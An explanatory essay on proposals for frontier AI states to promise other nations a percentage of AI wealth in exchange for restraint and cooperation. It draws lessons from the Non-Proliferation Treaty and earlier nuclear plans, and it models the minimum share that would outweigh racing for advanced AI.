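# Promising nations a share of AI wealth in exchange for international cooperation

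## What a promised national share of AI wealth is

A promised national share of AI wealth is a proposed bargain in which a state whose companies build the most capable artificial intelligence promises another state a set percentage of the wealth that AI will create, and the other state accepts limits on AI development in return. Suppose the United States promised Brazil half a percent of the yearly profits of American AI companies. In return, Brazil would refuse to host data centres that train AI above an agreed size and would let inspectors check. If the profits reached $2 trillion a year, Brazil would receive $10 billion a year. If profits were small, it would receive little. The usual model is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states renounced nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a pledge to pursue disarmament.

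In this example, Brazil offers restraint and participation. Restraint means not developing, stealing or hosting AI that the agreement forbids. Participation means joining a regime and meeting its requirements, such as accepting inspections or enforcing controls on chip sales.

Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose systems. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls the countries that host frontier AI developers frontier AI states. These are currently the United States and China, which is some months behind. All other countries are non-frontier states. Developers train and run their systems on compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Many of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,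 describes as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". OpenAI defines superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, as AI that beats the smartest humans even when they have AI to help them. The closer AI comes to either, the more a given percentage of its proceeds would be worth.

### Where the gains may end up

Few countries can build frontier AI because few can pay for the compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. By its count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average and never by more than 14.

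It is less certain that the wealth will be as concentrated as the hardware. If AI replaces much human labour, income will move from workers to the owners of AI systems, and countries that now compete on cheap labour may lose that advantage. Dennis and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also consider that AI's benefits may spread without anyone's help. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded openly available models hundreds of millions of times, and prices have been falling quickly. But cost was still a barrier when they wrote. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia.

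Use of AI could spread almost everywhere while the profits, and the taxes on them, stay in the countries where AI companies are based. An Ethiopian farmer may get excellent advice from an American company's model, but the Ethiopian treasury may receive little of what the company earns from it. A national share would be a claim on those earnings.

### What a percentage would be a percentage of

"AI wealth" has no settled measure, and the choice of measure can matter more than the percentage promised. Suppose a frontier state has a GDP of $30 trillion today, and its AI companies earn $1 trillion a year in profit ten years from now. One percent of those profits is $10 billion. If the state taxes the profits at 20%, one percent of the tax receipts is only $2 billion. If AI also raised the state's growth from 2% to 5% a year throughout the decade, GDP would reach about $49 trillion instead of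 $37 trillion, and one percent of the difference would be about $123 billion a year.

Each base has a weakness. Companies publish their profits, but they can shift them between countries or spend them on more chips before anyone takes a percentage. Dennis and colleagues also cite reporting that some leading developers were running at a loss. The government that makes the promise already has the tax receipts, so payment is simple, but it can shrink them by cutting the tax. Growth above a baseline includes gains that never appear in an AI company's accounts, such as those from a more productive car industry. But nobody can observe how fast the economy would have grown without AI, so the parties would have to agree on a baseline beforehand and keep to it.

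A more speculative option is to base the share on new physical resources. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (michel, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if AI progress goes very fast, the United States might be able to offer solar output in space or helium-3 from the Moon. Amounts of these resources would be harder to hide than profits, but the resources may never become available.

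### How a share differs from aid, trade and a domestic fund

Three features define a national share. The giver promises it before anyone knows how large the gains will be. A rule sets its size, so the giver does not choose a new amount each year. It is also conditional, so a state that breaks the agreed limits loses the money.

Development aid often comes with conditions, but donors set the amount in each budget. The closest thing to a rule is the United Nations target that rich countries give 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues report that five of 31 countries in the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, exceeded it in 2023. Donors can miss the target without penalty, so it does not fix the amount of aid they give.

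Market access is an even weaker promise, as foreign customers of the AI company Anthropic learned in June 2026. The US Commerce Secretary placed its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls covering every location outside the United States, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and Anthropic cut off all customers in response. Washington lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and foreign governments had no say in either decision.

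A one-off payment can satisfy two of the three conditions and most of the third. A frontier state can promise it early, write the sum into a treaty and withhold it until the other side complies. But a fixed sum does not grow with the gains from AI, and forecasts of those gains differ enormously. Some economists expect AI to have a modest effect on growth, while others think governments should plan for sweeping automation within a decade. A payment that looks generous under the first forecast would look small under the second. A one-off payment also gives the recipient no reason to keep complying after receiving it, whereas the giver can suspend a yearly share.

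Domestic wealth funds come closest in form to a promised national share of AI wealth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, released in April 2026 as a set of early and exploratory ideas, suggests a Public Wealth Fund. According to the passage quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would give "every citizen" a stake in AI-driven growth by holding long-term assets, and it could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open who would pay into the fund. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5% of market value on companies above a certain size, payable in shares.

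By July, OpenAI was in early talks about leading American AI companies each placing 5% of their equity in a government vehicle, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, its own 5% would be worth $42.6 billion. Senator Bernie Sanders sought a much larger share. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI firms, with the stock going into a sovereign wealth fund.

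Americans would receive a dividend from such a fund for being American, without being asked for restraint in return. People in other countries would get nothing, although OpenAI did write that the solutions "must ultimately be global". The domestic funds still matter to the international bargain because both would draw on the same companies. A foreign government's share would therefore compete with the claims of the promising government's own voters.

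### Which motives make the share an inducement

A national share is one form of benefit sharing, which means any effort to spread the gains of AI across borders. Dennis and colleagues sort these efforts by what is shared. A frontier state can share the compute, data, technical talent and knowledge of training methods that go into building AI. It can share access to finished systems, for example through subsidies, lower prices in poorer countries or openly downloadable models. Or it can share financial proceeds.

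A percentage rule suits money best. A state could also promise a fixed fraction of its compute, since cloud providers can measure out capacity quite precisely, but access to a model has no obvious total to take a percentage of. Money also lets the recipient decide what to spend it on. Chips are of little use to a country that lacks engineers and steady electricity, and about a third of the world's population lacks the reliable internet connection needed to use a shared model.

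The GovAI report also distinguishes three motives for sharing. The first is inclusive growth, meaning faster development in low- and middle-income countries. The second is technological self-determination, meaning a country's capacity to develop and regulate technology according to its own needs. Dennis and colleagues say both could be described as altruistic. The third is geopolitical, in that frontier states share to win cooperation on AI governance or to advance their own interests.

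A share is an inducement only when the giver's motive is geopolitical, because that giver is paying for restraint and has a reason to stop paying if the recipient doesn't comply. A giver who wants the country to grow has no such reason, since the country needs growth whether or not it admits inspectors. Conditions can also defeat the aim of supporting a country's self-determination, for example by requiring it to promise not to build models that compete with the giver's.

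A promised share of AI wealth is conditional because the giver gains only if the recipient changes what it does. Some other geopolitical sharing works without conditions. The United States shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, because collisions in orbit hurt everyone. For the same reason, a state with frontier AI might share tools for cyber defence or for spotting epidemics.

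This makes some advocates of benefit sharing uneasy. A contributor to Tech Policy Press warns that strategic sharing could reinforce American dominance and concentrate power further around the United States and China, without giving countries of the Global Majority (roughly, those outside the rich West) much AI capacity of their own. The worry is fair, because recipients would still depend on the giver even if a rule fixed their share. The rule would remove part of the giver's discretion, which would give recipients some protection against demands for new concessions every year. But a government that had built its budget around the payments would be worse off than before if they stopped.

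There is also a moral objection to attaching any conditions. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing directly to it. They draw on human rights, beneficence, the luck of where one is born, the shared knowledge behind any invention, and injustice in the global economy. If they are right, a frontier state cannot honestly offer as a reward what it already owes. But the amount it owes may differ from the amount needed to secure another state's cooperation. The human-rights argument, for example, loses its force once people's basic needs are met, while the amount needed to secure a state's cooperation depends on what that state gives up, however rich or poor its people are. A frontier state could therefore owe everyone a minimum share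 and still bargain over a conditional share above it.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

How much a frontier state can safely offer depends on whether it is sharing benefits or power, a distinction michel draws in *Sharing the AI Windfall*. Benefit sharing, such as aid money, passes on gains without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power sharing changes that balance by giving the recipient control over advanced AI or a capability that could threaten the giver. Clear examples include handing over the weights of a frontier model (the numbers that make up the trained system, which anyone with enough compute can run), providing offensive military technology, or granting a veto over what the giver develops next.

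Unmonitored access to a top model is harder to classify. Suppose the model stays on American servers and a foreign ministry may query it without anyone reading the traffic. The United States keeps control in one sense, because it can still cut the connection, as it did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. But while the connection lasts, the ministry could use the model to find weaknesses in American computer networks or to speed up a weapons programme, and it would keep whatever it learned. The post counts this as power sharing, which seems right. Monitoring the traffic or offering a model one to three generations old would move the case back towards benefit sharing.

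A rough test is to imagine the two governments falling out and ask how the recipient could still use what it had received against the giver. The answer depends partly on the recipient, since the same access would add more to the threat from a military rival than from a small ally. Money is mostly safe by this test, but a very large payment that the giver cannot take back can pay for chips and engineers, and Michel concedes that such payments start to look like power sharing too.

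A benefit that the giver can revoke is safe to offer but, for the same reason, gives the recipient little security. In michel's example, the United States wants China to stop developing extremely advanced AI. China might well refuse an offer of benefits alone, because once it had stopped, the United States could keep the technology and end the payments, leaving China with little in return. Money may be enough for small requests, but persuading a rival to abandon its AI programme may require offering it a share of power.

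### What has to be true for the bargain to work

The case for promising national shares rests on five premises.

1. **The state's cooperation is worth buying.** Its restraint or participation has to be worth more to the frontier state than the share costs. Most countries could not build frontier AI if they tried, so paying them merely to abstain would buy very little.
2. **The share beats the state's outside option,** meaning what it can expect if it refuses. The smallest share that leaves it no worse off is its minimum acceptable share. The more AI's benefits spread through ordinary trade to states that sign nothing, the higher that minimum climbs.
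3. **States can agree on a division.** They need a division formula, a rule that turns facts such as population or GDP into shares of a total. Dennis and colleagues leave open whether states should receive equal shares, whether resources should follow population, and whether the least developed should get more.
4. **The frontier state will keep its promise.** A deal faces a commitment problem when one side will later be able to break it and gain by doing so. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others, since no one could then punish the leader for defaulting.
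5. **The recipient is the right one.** Money paid to a government may never reach its people. Paying individuals directly invites the complaint that foreigners are deciding how a country's resources should be spent.

These premises are in tension. A larger share is more likely to exceed what a country could get without cooperating, but it also costs the frontier state more and increases what that state would save by defaulting. Paying citizens directly might keep the money away from a corrupt ministry, but the government has to admit the inspectors, and it may not sign an agreement if it never handles the money.

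## What the nuclear bargain promised and what it achieved

Nearly every state that renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept its word. It is much less clear whether the help promised in return contributed to this, and the treaty promises less help than its reputation as a model suggests.

### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and parts of its government were willing to give them up. Consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote a plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, because the planners thought inspection was too weak to restrain governments that ran dangerous plants themselves. States could still run ordinary power plants with fuel from the authority.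 A later article from the IAEA, the UN's atomic energy agency, describes the proposed authority as an embryo of world government.

The plan also offered some protection against betrayal. The authority would spread its reactors and factories across several countries, so that no single power would hold all of them if the arrangement broke down (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Each host would then have had a start towards a bomb, so the plan shared power as well as benefits.

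Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, changed it in ways that favoured the United States. He insisted on punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, when the United States would have given up almost nothing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, and only then work out how to check compliance.

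On 30 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a contemporary newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

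More generous terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* recounts that Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to defeat the plan. Peaceful atomic energy was a poor substitute for a weapon that a rival already had. An American offer to pay China to abandon frontier AI would face the same difficulty.

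### Atoms for Peace and the founding of the agency

Seven years later the United States made a smaller offer. In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissile material (material that can sustain a chain reaction) to a common pool. A new international agency would store the material and distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity, especially in the "power-starved areas of the world".

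This pool resembles a national share of AI wealth more closely than anything in the later treaty, because the leading states would have handed over part of what they owned for others to use. It also had a military purpose, since material in the pool could not be used for bombs. But Eisenhower left the size of each contribution to private talks. The United States then offered 5,000 kg of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever the others gave, while the Soviet Union offered 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, argues that no inducement would have persuaded the Soviet Union to give up much of a material it still found scarce. The pool came to nothing, and between 1952 and 1960 the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet arsenal from 50 to 1,700.

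The pool would have lacked customers in any case. Eisenhower had said that nuclear electricity was already available, but it did not become competitive until the 1960s. By 1957, as Fischer recalls in *Looking back*, there was a glut of nuclear material. The agency was also supposed to be the world's clearing house for secret nuclear knowledge, but a 1955 UN conference in Geneva made almost all of it public before the agency existed. States could therefore get much of what the agency offered without it. A promise to share AI models could lose its value in the same way if free models caught up. A percentage of profits would adjust automatically, although it too would shrink if free models took the companies' customers.

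The IAEA began work in 1957. The *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (United Nations, 1956) requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. At first it did little of either. It had no safeguards (the inspections and accounts that show whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons), and its staff turned to technical assistance for developing countries and the use of radioisotopes in fields such as medicine. In 1963 American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge because both governments now wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. This common interest allowed them to build an inspection system and negotiate a treaty.

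### What each side owes under the treaty

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The main duties are in the first six articles of the text, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*.

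| Article | Who owes the duty | What they owe |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | To give nuclear weapons to nobody, and to help no non-nuclear state make or acquire them |
| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Not to receive, make or seek help in making any nuclear explosive |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states, and everyone who exports to them | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, and to export such material only under safeguards |
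| IV | All parties, and especially those with the technology | To respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information |
| V | All parties | To work towards giving non-nuclear states any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, at a low price |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |

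The non-nuclear states have precise duties. Under Article III, a state that joins late must open talks on a safeguards agreement by the day it joins and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months. Inspectors can then compare the state's records of nuclear material with what is in its plants.

The main reward, in Article IV, is vague by comparison. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2005) describes the treaty as a system of rewards and benefits for states that forgo nuclear weapons. The first half of Article IV only confirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy that the drafters called "inalienable", so states had it before they signed. In the second half, parties "in a position to do so" undertake to help develop nuclear energy, with due consideration for the needs of poorer regions. The drafters did not specify how much help anyone owes, which countries should get it, or by when.

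Under the AI bargain imagined earlier, Brazil could check whether the United States had underpaid by looking up the profits of American AI companies and calculating half a percent. A country that asked for a power reactor under Article IV and received a training course instead could complain, but it couldn't cite a specific amount it was owed.

The drafters came closest to a pricing rule in Article V, which required the charge for nuclear explosive devices to be as low as possible and to exclude the cost of research. At the time, some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. This never became practical, so the treaty's most carefully specified benefit turned out to be worthless.

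Much of the help under Article IV depends on what donors choose to give. The United States is the largest contributor to the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, but it is not obliged to keep giving. In 2018 an American official, in remarks on the website New Paradigms Forum, put US voluntary contributions since 2010 at more than $374 million. That is somewhat under $50 million a year for a programme that serves most of the developing world.

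The agency also gave this help to states that had not accepted the bargain. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists technical assistance that the IAEA provided between 1997 and 2007 to countries outside the treaty. Since states could get this help without signing, it did not make signing more attractive.

The treaty's record is therefore evidence about a weaker promise than the one that advocates of an AI share have in mind.

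### Whether nuclear help bought restraint

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 have joined the treaty. This is a remarkable result, but the help may not have caused it, since many members had neither the industry to build a bomb nor an enemy that would make one worth having.

The effect of civilian nuclear help is hard to measure because it can both discourage and aid a weapons programme. A state that depends on foreign reactors and fuel risks losing that supply if it seeks weapons. But its engineers can train on the same reactors, which also produce material that a weapons programme could use. Most of the statistical studies measure only the net effect.

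Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, studied more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced threats to their security. The pattern held even for help that suppliers usually consider harmless, such as training scientists or providing research reactors, and Fuhrmann concludes that no form of nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof.

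On its face, this suggests that the nuclear bargain's reward encouraged what it was meant to prevent. However, a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil agreements as a cover or a first step, and statistical controls can only partly account for that. The number of agreements is also a poor measure of how much equipment changed hands.

Suppliers' motives also limit what we can conclude about conditional rewards from Fuhrmann's result. In a companion study, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that suppliers mostly gave help to strengthen their allies, to court the enemies of their enemies and to support other democracies. He found very little support for the idea that they were acting on non-proliferation norms. If suppliers did not choose recipients for their restraint, we cannot learn much from the data about what would happen if they did.

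The IAEA's own assistance is closer to what Article IV promises. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, note that earlier research had ignored this assistance, although it is the most widely available source of nuclear help. Using data on the agency's projects since the early 1970s, they found that states were more likely to seek weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. Fuel-cycle help is a small part of the agency's work. Far more of its projects use radiation and radioisotopes in fields such as medicine and farming, which brings a country no closer to a bomb.

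Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) soon replied to Fuhrmann's conclusions in the same journal, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Kroenig's own research attributes the danger to a much narrower class of help, which he calls sensitive assistance. It covers weapon designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. On his account, a state that receives an ordinary power reactor is in a very different position from one that receives an enrichment plant.

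Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often have held back weapons programmes in developing countries. In his main case, Yugoslavia under Tito, foreign training and contacts gave nuclear scientists more power over their own careers, including the option of leaving. A government cannot easily build a bomb if its best physicists would rather work abroad or on something else. One country cannot establish the general claim, but it shows that training more scientists does not always increase a state's capacity to build weapons.

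Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes, rather than countries with more or fewer agreements. He found that the link between energy programmes and the spread of weapons is overstated. He agrees that such programmes make a state more capable of building a bomb, but argues that they also attract foreign attention, which makes other governments more likely to discover secret weapons work and put pressure on the state early. A country that relies on imported fuel and equipment also has more to lose from sanctions.

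The findings are compatible. Nuclear help can raise a state's capacity to build weapons, while dependence on suppliers makes the state less willing to use that capacity. Which effect is stronger depends on the kind of help and on what the suppliers do next. Miller's mechanism, dependence on suppliers, is the encouraging part for sharing AI wealth. Regular payments would give a recipient something to lose, much as imported fuel does, and they would add less to its ability to build dangerous AI than chips or training would.

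### India's test of 1974

India is the hardest case for defenders of the bargain. In the 1950s Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but no IAEA inspectors checked. Indian engineers separated plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in a nuclear device that they detonated on 18 May 1974.

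The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The label was less absurd than it now sounds, because the treaty's drafters had taken peaceful explosions seriously and given them their own article. But the same device could dig a harbour or destroy a city, so Article II covers every kind of nuclear explosive.

India had refused to sign the treaty, so it broke none of its articles. If it had signed, it would have had to place the reactor under safeguards. The case is therefore stronger evidence against help given on trust than against help that comes with inspections.

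Still, the test made it harder for countries that had renounced weapons to buy the technology they had expected in return. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules. A 1978 US law imposed new conditions on American exports, which Fischer treats as the end of Atoms for Peace. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, so it could import reactors and fuel without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. A government deciding whether to accept limits on AI could reasonably ask whether those who refused would later get the same money.

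### Other reasons why states held back

Fischer, who worked for the IAEA for more than two decades, thinks that security needs decided which countries built the bomb, not the early American monopoly or the later export controls. The cases broadly support him. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons, but they had American protection and did not build them. South Africa, which had received an American research reactor with highly enriched fuel, built six bombs when it felt isolated and threatened. It dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, after the threats on its borders had receded.

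Pressure mattered too, and it often worked through the same relationships as the help. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium. The United States made clear that the purchase would endanger both the alliance and South Korea's supply of American civil nuclear technology, and South Korea dropped the plan. It is impossible to say how much of that decision was due to the alliance and how much to the technology. A frontier state that offered its allies a share of AI wealth would face the same uncertainty about how much of their cooperation was due to the money.

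Suppliers' export controls and the demands of a weapons programme explain part of the rest. A programme takes years and a large part of a small country's scientific workforce, and export controls make it slower and more expensive. The controls can give other pressures time to work even if, as Fischer argues, they do not determine the outcome.

A few deals exchanged benefits for restraint more directly. Making nuclear fuel can bring a country close to a bomb, and in 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to do it in exchange for civil nuclear cooperation with the United States. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* covers that agreement and a later one with Taiwan on the same terms, which admirers call the gold standard. The Emirates had no fuel plants to close and wanted reactors soon, so they gave up little by agreeing. Taiwan relied on American support against China.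 These deals suggest that a specific benefit can persuade a state to accept a specific limit that requires little sacrifice, but they do not show that it could persuade a state that felt threatened to make a large one.

On the most plausible reading of the record, security mattered most, followed by pressure and then the promised benefits. The benefits seem to have helped most where suppliers could credibly threaten to withdraw them.

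### The complaint about disarmament and status

Non-nuclear states also expected disarmament in return for their restraint. Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date", but it sets no deadline and no limit on warheads. The combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. It has fallen steeply since, but all five recognised nuclear-weapon states still have nuclear weapons almost sixty years after the treaty opened for signature.

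The nuclear-weapon states reply that they promised negotiations rather than a result, and that the reductions since the Cold War are real. The first claim is hard to sustain, because the judges of the International Court of Justice agreed unanimously in 1996 that states must conclude such negotiations as well as pursue them. Recent events have weakened the second. Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The treaty's term ended in 2026.

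For a time the non-nuclear states had some leverage. Under Article X, a conference had to decide after 25 years whether the treaty would continue indefinitely or only for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have let the non-nuclear states threaten not to renew if disarmament stalled. They lost that leverage in May 1995, when the conference extended the treaty indefinitely. Many of these states have since backed a separate treaty, adopted in 2017, that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

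The other grievance is unequal status. The treaty sets a cut-off date in 1967 for which states may have nuclear weapons, and a non-nuclear member can do nothing to change its category. Some also complain that suppliers treat their peaceful programmes with suspicion despite Article IV. The Iran Daily, a state-run newspaper, makes this complaint on behalf of a government whose secret nuclear work gave others reason for suspicion, but governments with better records have made it too.

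A measurable share of AI wealth would avoid part of this problem, because recipients could see at once if the frontier state fell behind on its payments. The payments would do less to address unequal status, since a country that agreed never to train frontier AI would still be accepting a permanent division between states that may build the technology and states that may not.

### How far the analogy reaches AI

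The comparison with nuclear governance is popular among AI developers, and scholars use it too. Sam Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an international regulator on the scale of the IAEA, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has cited the same agency as a guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which propose regimes that pair restrictions with shared benefits.

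Wasil and colleagues studied five agreements on technologies with both civil and military uses. Two of the institutions involved, the IAEA and the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, offer members help with peaceful uses, and the researchers suggest that an AI agreement could attract members in the same way. Their evidence shows that negotiators included such benefits, but not that the benefits changed anyone's decision.

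Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review proposed AI treaties in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and judge benefit sharing and trade to be the most promising incentives for joining. They cite research finding that treaties are more effective when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. A share of profits that stops when a state breaks the rules would have both features, which Article IV largely lacks.

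*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, makes three objections to the analogy. AI is a general-purpose technology, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. And a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI gradually becomes more useful. Zaidi and Dafoe, who are more sympathetic to the comparison, add that private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades.

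Because AI has so many uses, a frontier state has far more to offer than the suppliers of reactors ever had, but a country that gave up AI altogether would also give up much of its future economy. A workable agreement would therefore have to forbid something narrow. Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed regulate only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. But better methods keep reducing the computing power that a given ability requires, and some researchers want to revise the limits every couple of months. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty has meant the same thing since 1968, whereas a state that signed an AI agreement of this kind would accept a limit that others could keep tightening.

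The ease of copying AI is a more serious problem. A state that can download a model nearly as good as the best has little to fear from refusing the deal or losing access. Smugglers have also moved advanced chips to China despite American controls. But the gap between a good model and the best one may matter a great deal for the most dangerous abilities, and training the best models still takes enormous numbers of chips. Hatz describes work by Baker (2023) on nuclear verification, which suggests that an AI agreement could become about as manageable to verify as a nuclear treaty if inspectors concentrated on chips. The objection is stronger against a regime meant to control all AI than against one aimed at the few largest training runs. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the Baruch Plan, that partial and targeted enforcement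 may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

Eisenhower could pledge 5,000 kg of uranium because his government owned it. AI profits belong to private companies, so an American president who wanted to promise Brazil half a percent of them would first need Congress to tax the companies or take a stake in them.

Hatz replies to the critics that even a loose comparison can be useful, because nuclear history gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, widens the range of proposals that people take seriously, and contains failures to learn from. This is a persuasive case for borrowing particular lessons, such as the need to put a number on the promised benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a treaty that worked for uranium to work for AI.

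Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) raise a problem that would remain even if AI resembled nuclear technology in every way. They argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. The United States and China have reached no such understanding about AI. Without one, a country that turned down an American offer might receive a Chinese one, and the two powers would be bidding against each other for other countries' cooperation.

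## When a promised share is worth more than racing

A state that could win a race to superintelligence gives up far more by holding back than Brazil would by refusing to host a data centre. The United States and China would each want to know what size of guaranteed share is worth more than a chance of winning everything.

### The minimum acceptable share

For these two states, the alternative to cooperating is racing. The smallest share they would accept is therefore the guaranteed amount worth exactly as much to them as the gamble of racing, which economists call a certainty equivalent.

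To work it out, a state lists the possible outcomes of racing, estimates how likely each one is, and decides how much it values each. It then takes the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. The minimum acceptable share is the guaranteed amount whose value equals that average. Suppose a race has two outcomes: the state wins and controls W, with probability p, or it loses and keeps L. If u stands for the value the state puts on an amount of resources, its minimum m satisfies:

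u(m) = p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L)

The state should prefer any share above m to racing. Two states can strike a deal if their minimums add up to less than the total they have to divide.

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies this to the United States and China in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). In the paper's example, each country controls 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1. Each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 1,000 to 10,000. Value is the base-10 logarithm of resources: 1 unit has a value of 0, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4.

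At even odds, racing has an average value of 2, so each state's minimum is 100 units. An equal split would give each state 5,000 units, fifty times that minimum.

More generally, a state with a probability p of winning gets an average value of 4p from racing, so it would accept any share above 10^(4p) units. A state with a 10% chance would accept about 2.5 units out of 10,000. This is only a quarter of what it controls today, but it can't choose to keep what it has today, and racing would probably leave it with 1 unit.

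These minimums are this low only if the loser loses nearly everything. If nuclear weapons still protected the loser's original 10 units, the minimum would rise from 100 to about 316 units for a state with even odds, and from 2.5 to about 20 units for the state with a 10% chance of winning.

### Why the room for a deal shrinks

Half of the total, 5,000 units, has a value of about 3.7. A state therefore prefers racing to an equal split when 4p exceeds 3.7, or when its chance of winning, p, is above about 92%. If each state's chance is between about 8% and 92%, both prefer an equal split. Outside that range a deal is still possible, but the leader will insist on more than half.

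The table applies Forethought's formula to a range of odds. The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after each state receives its minimum.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum | Rival's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

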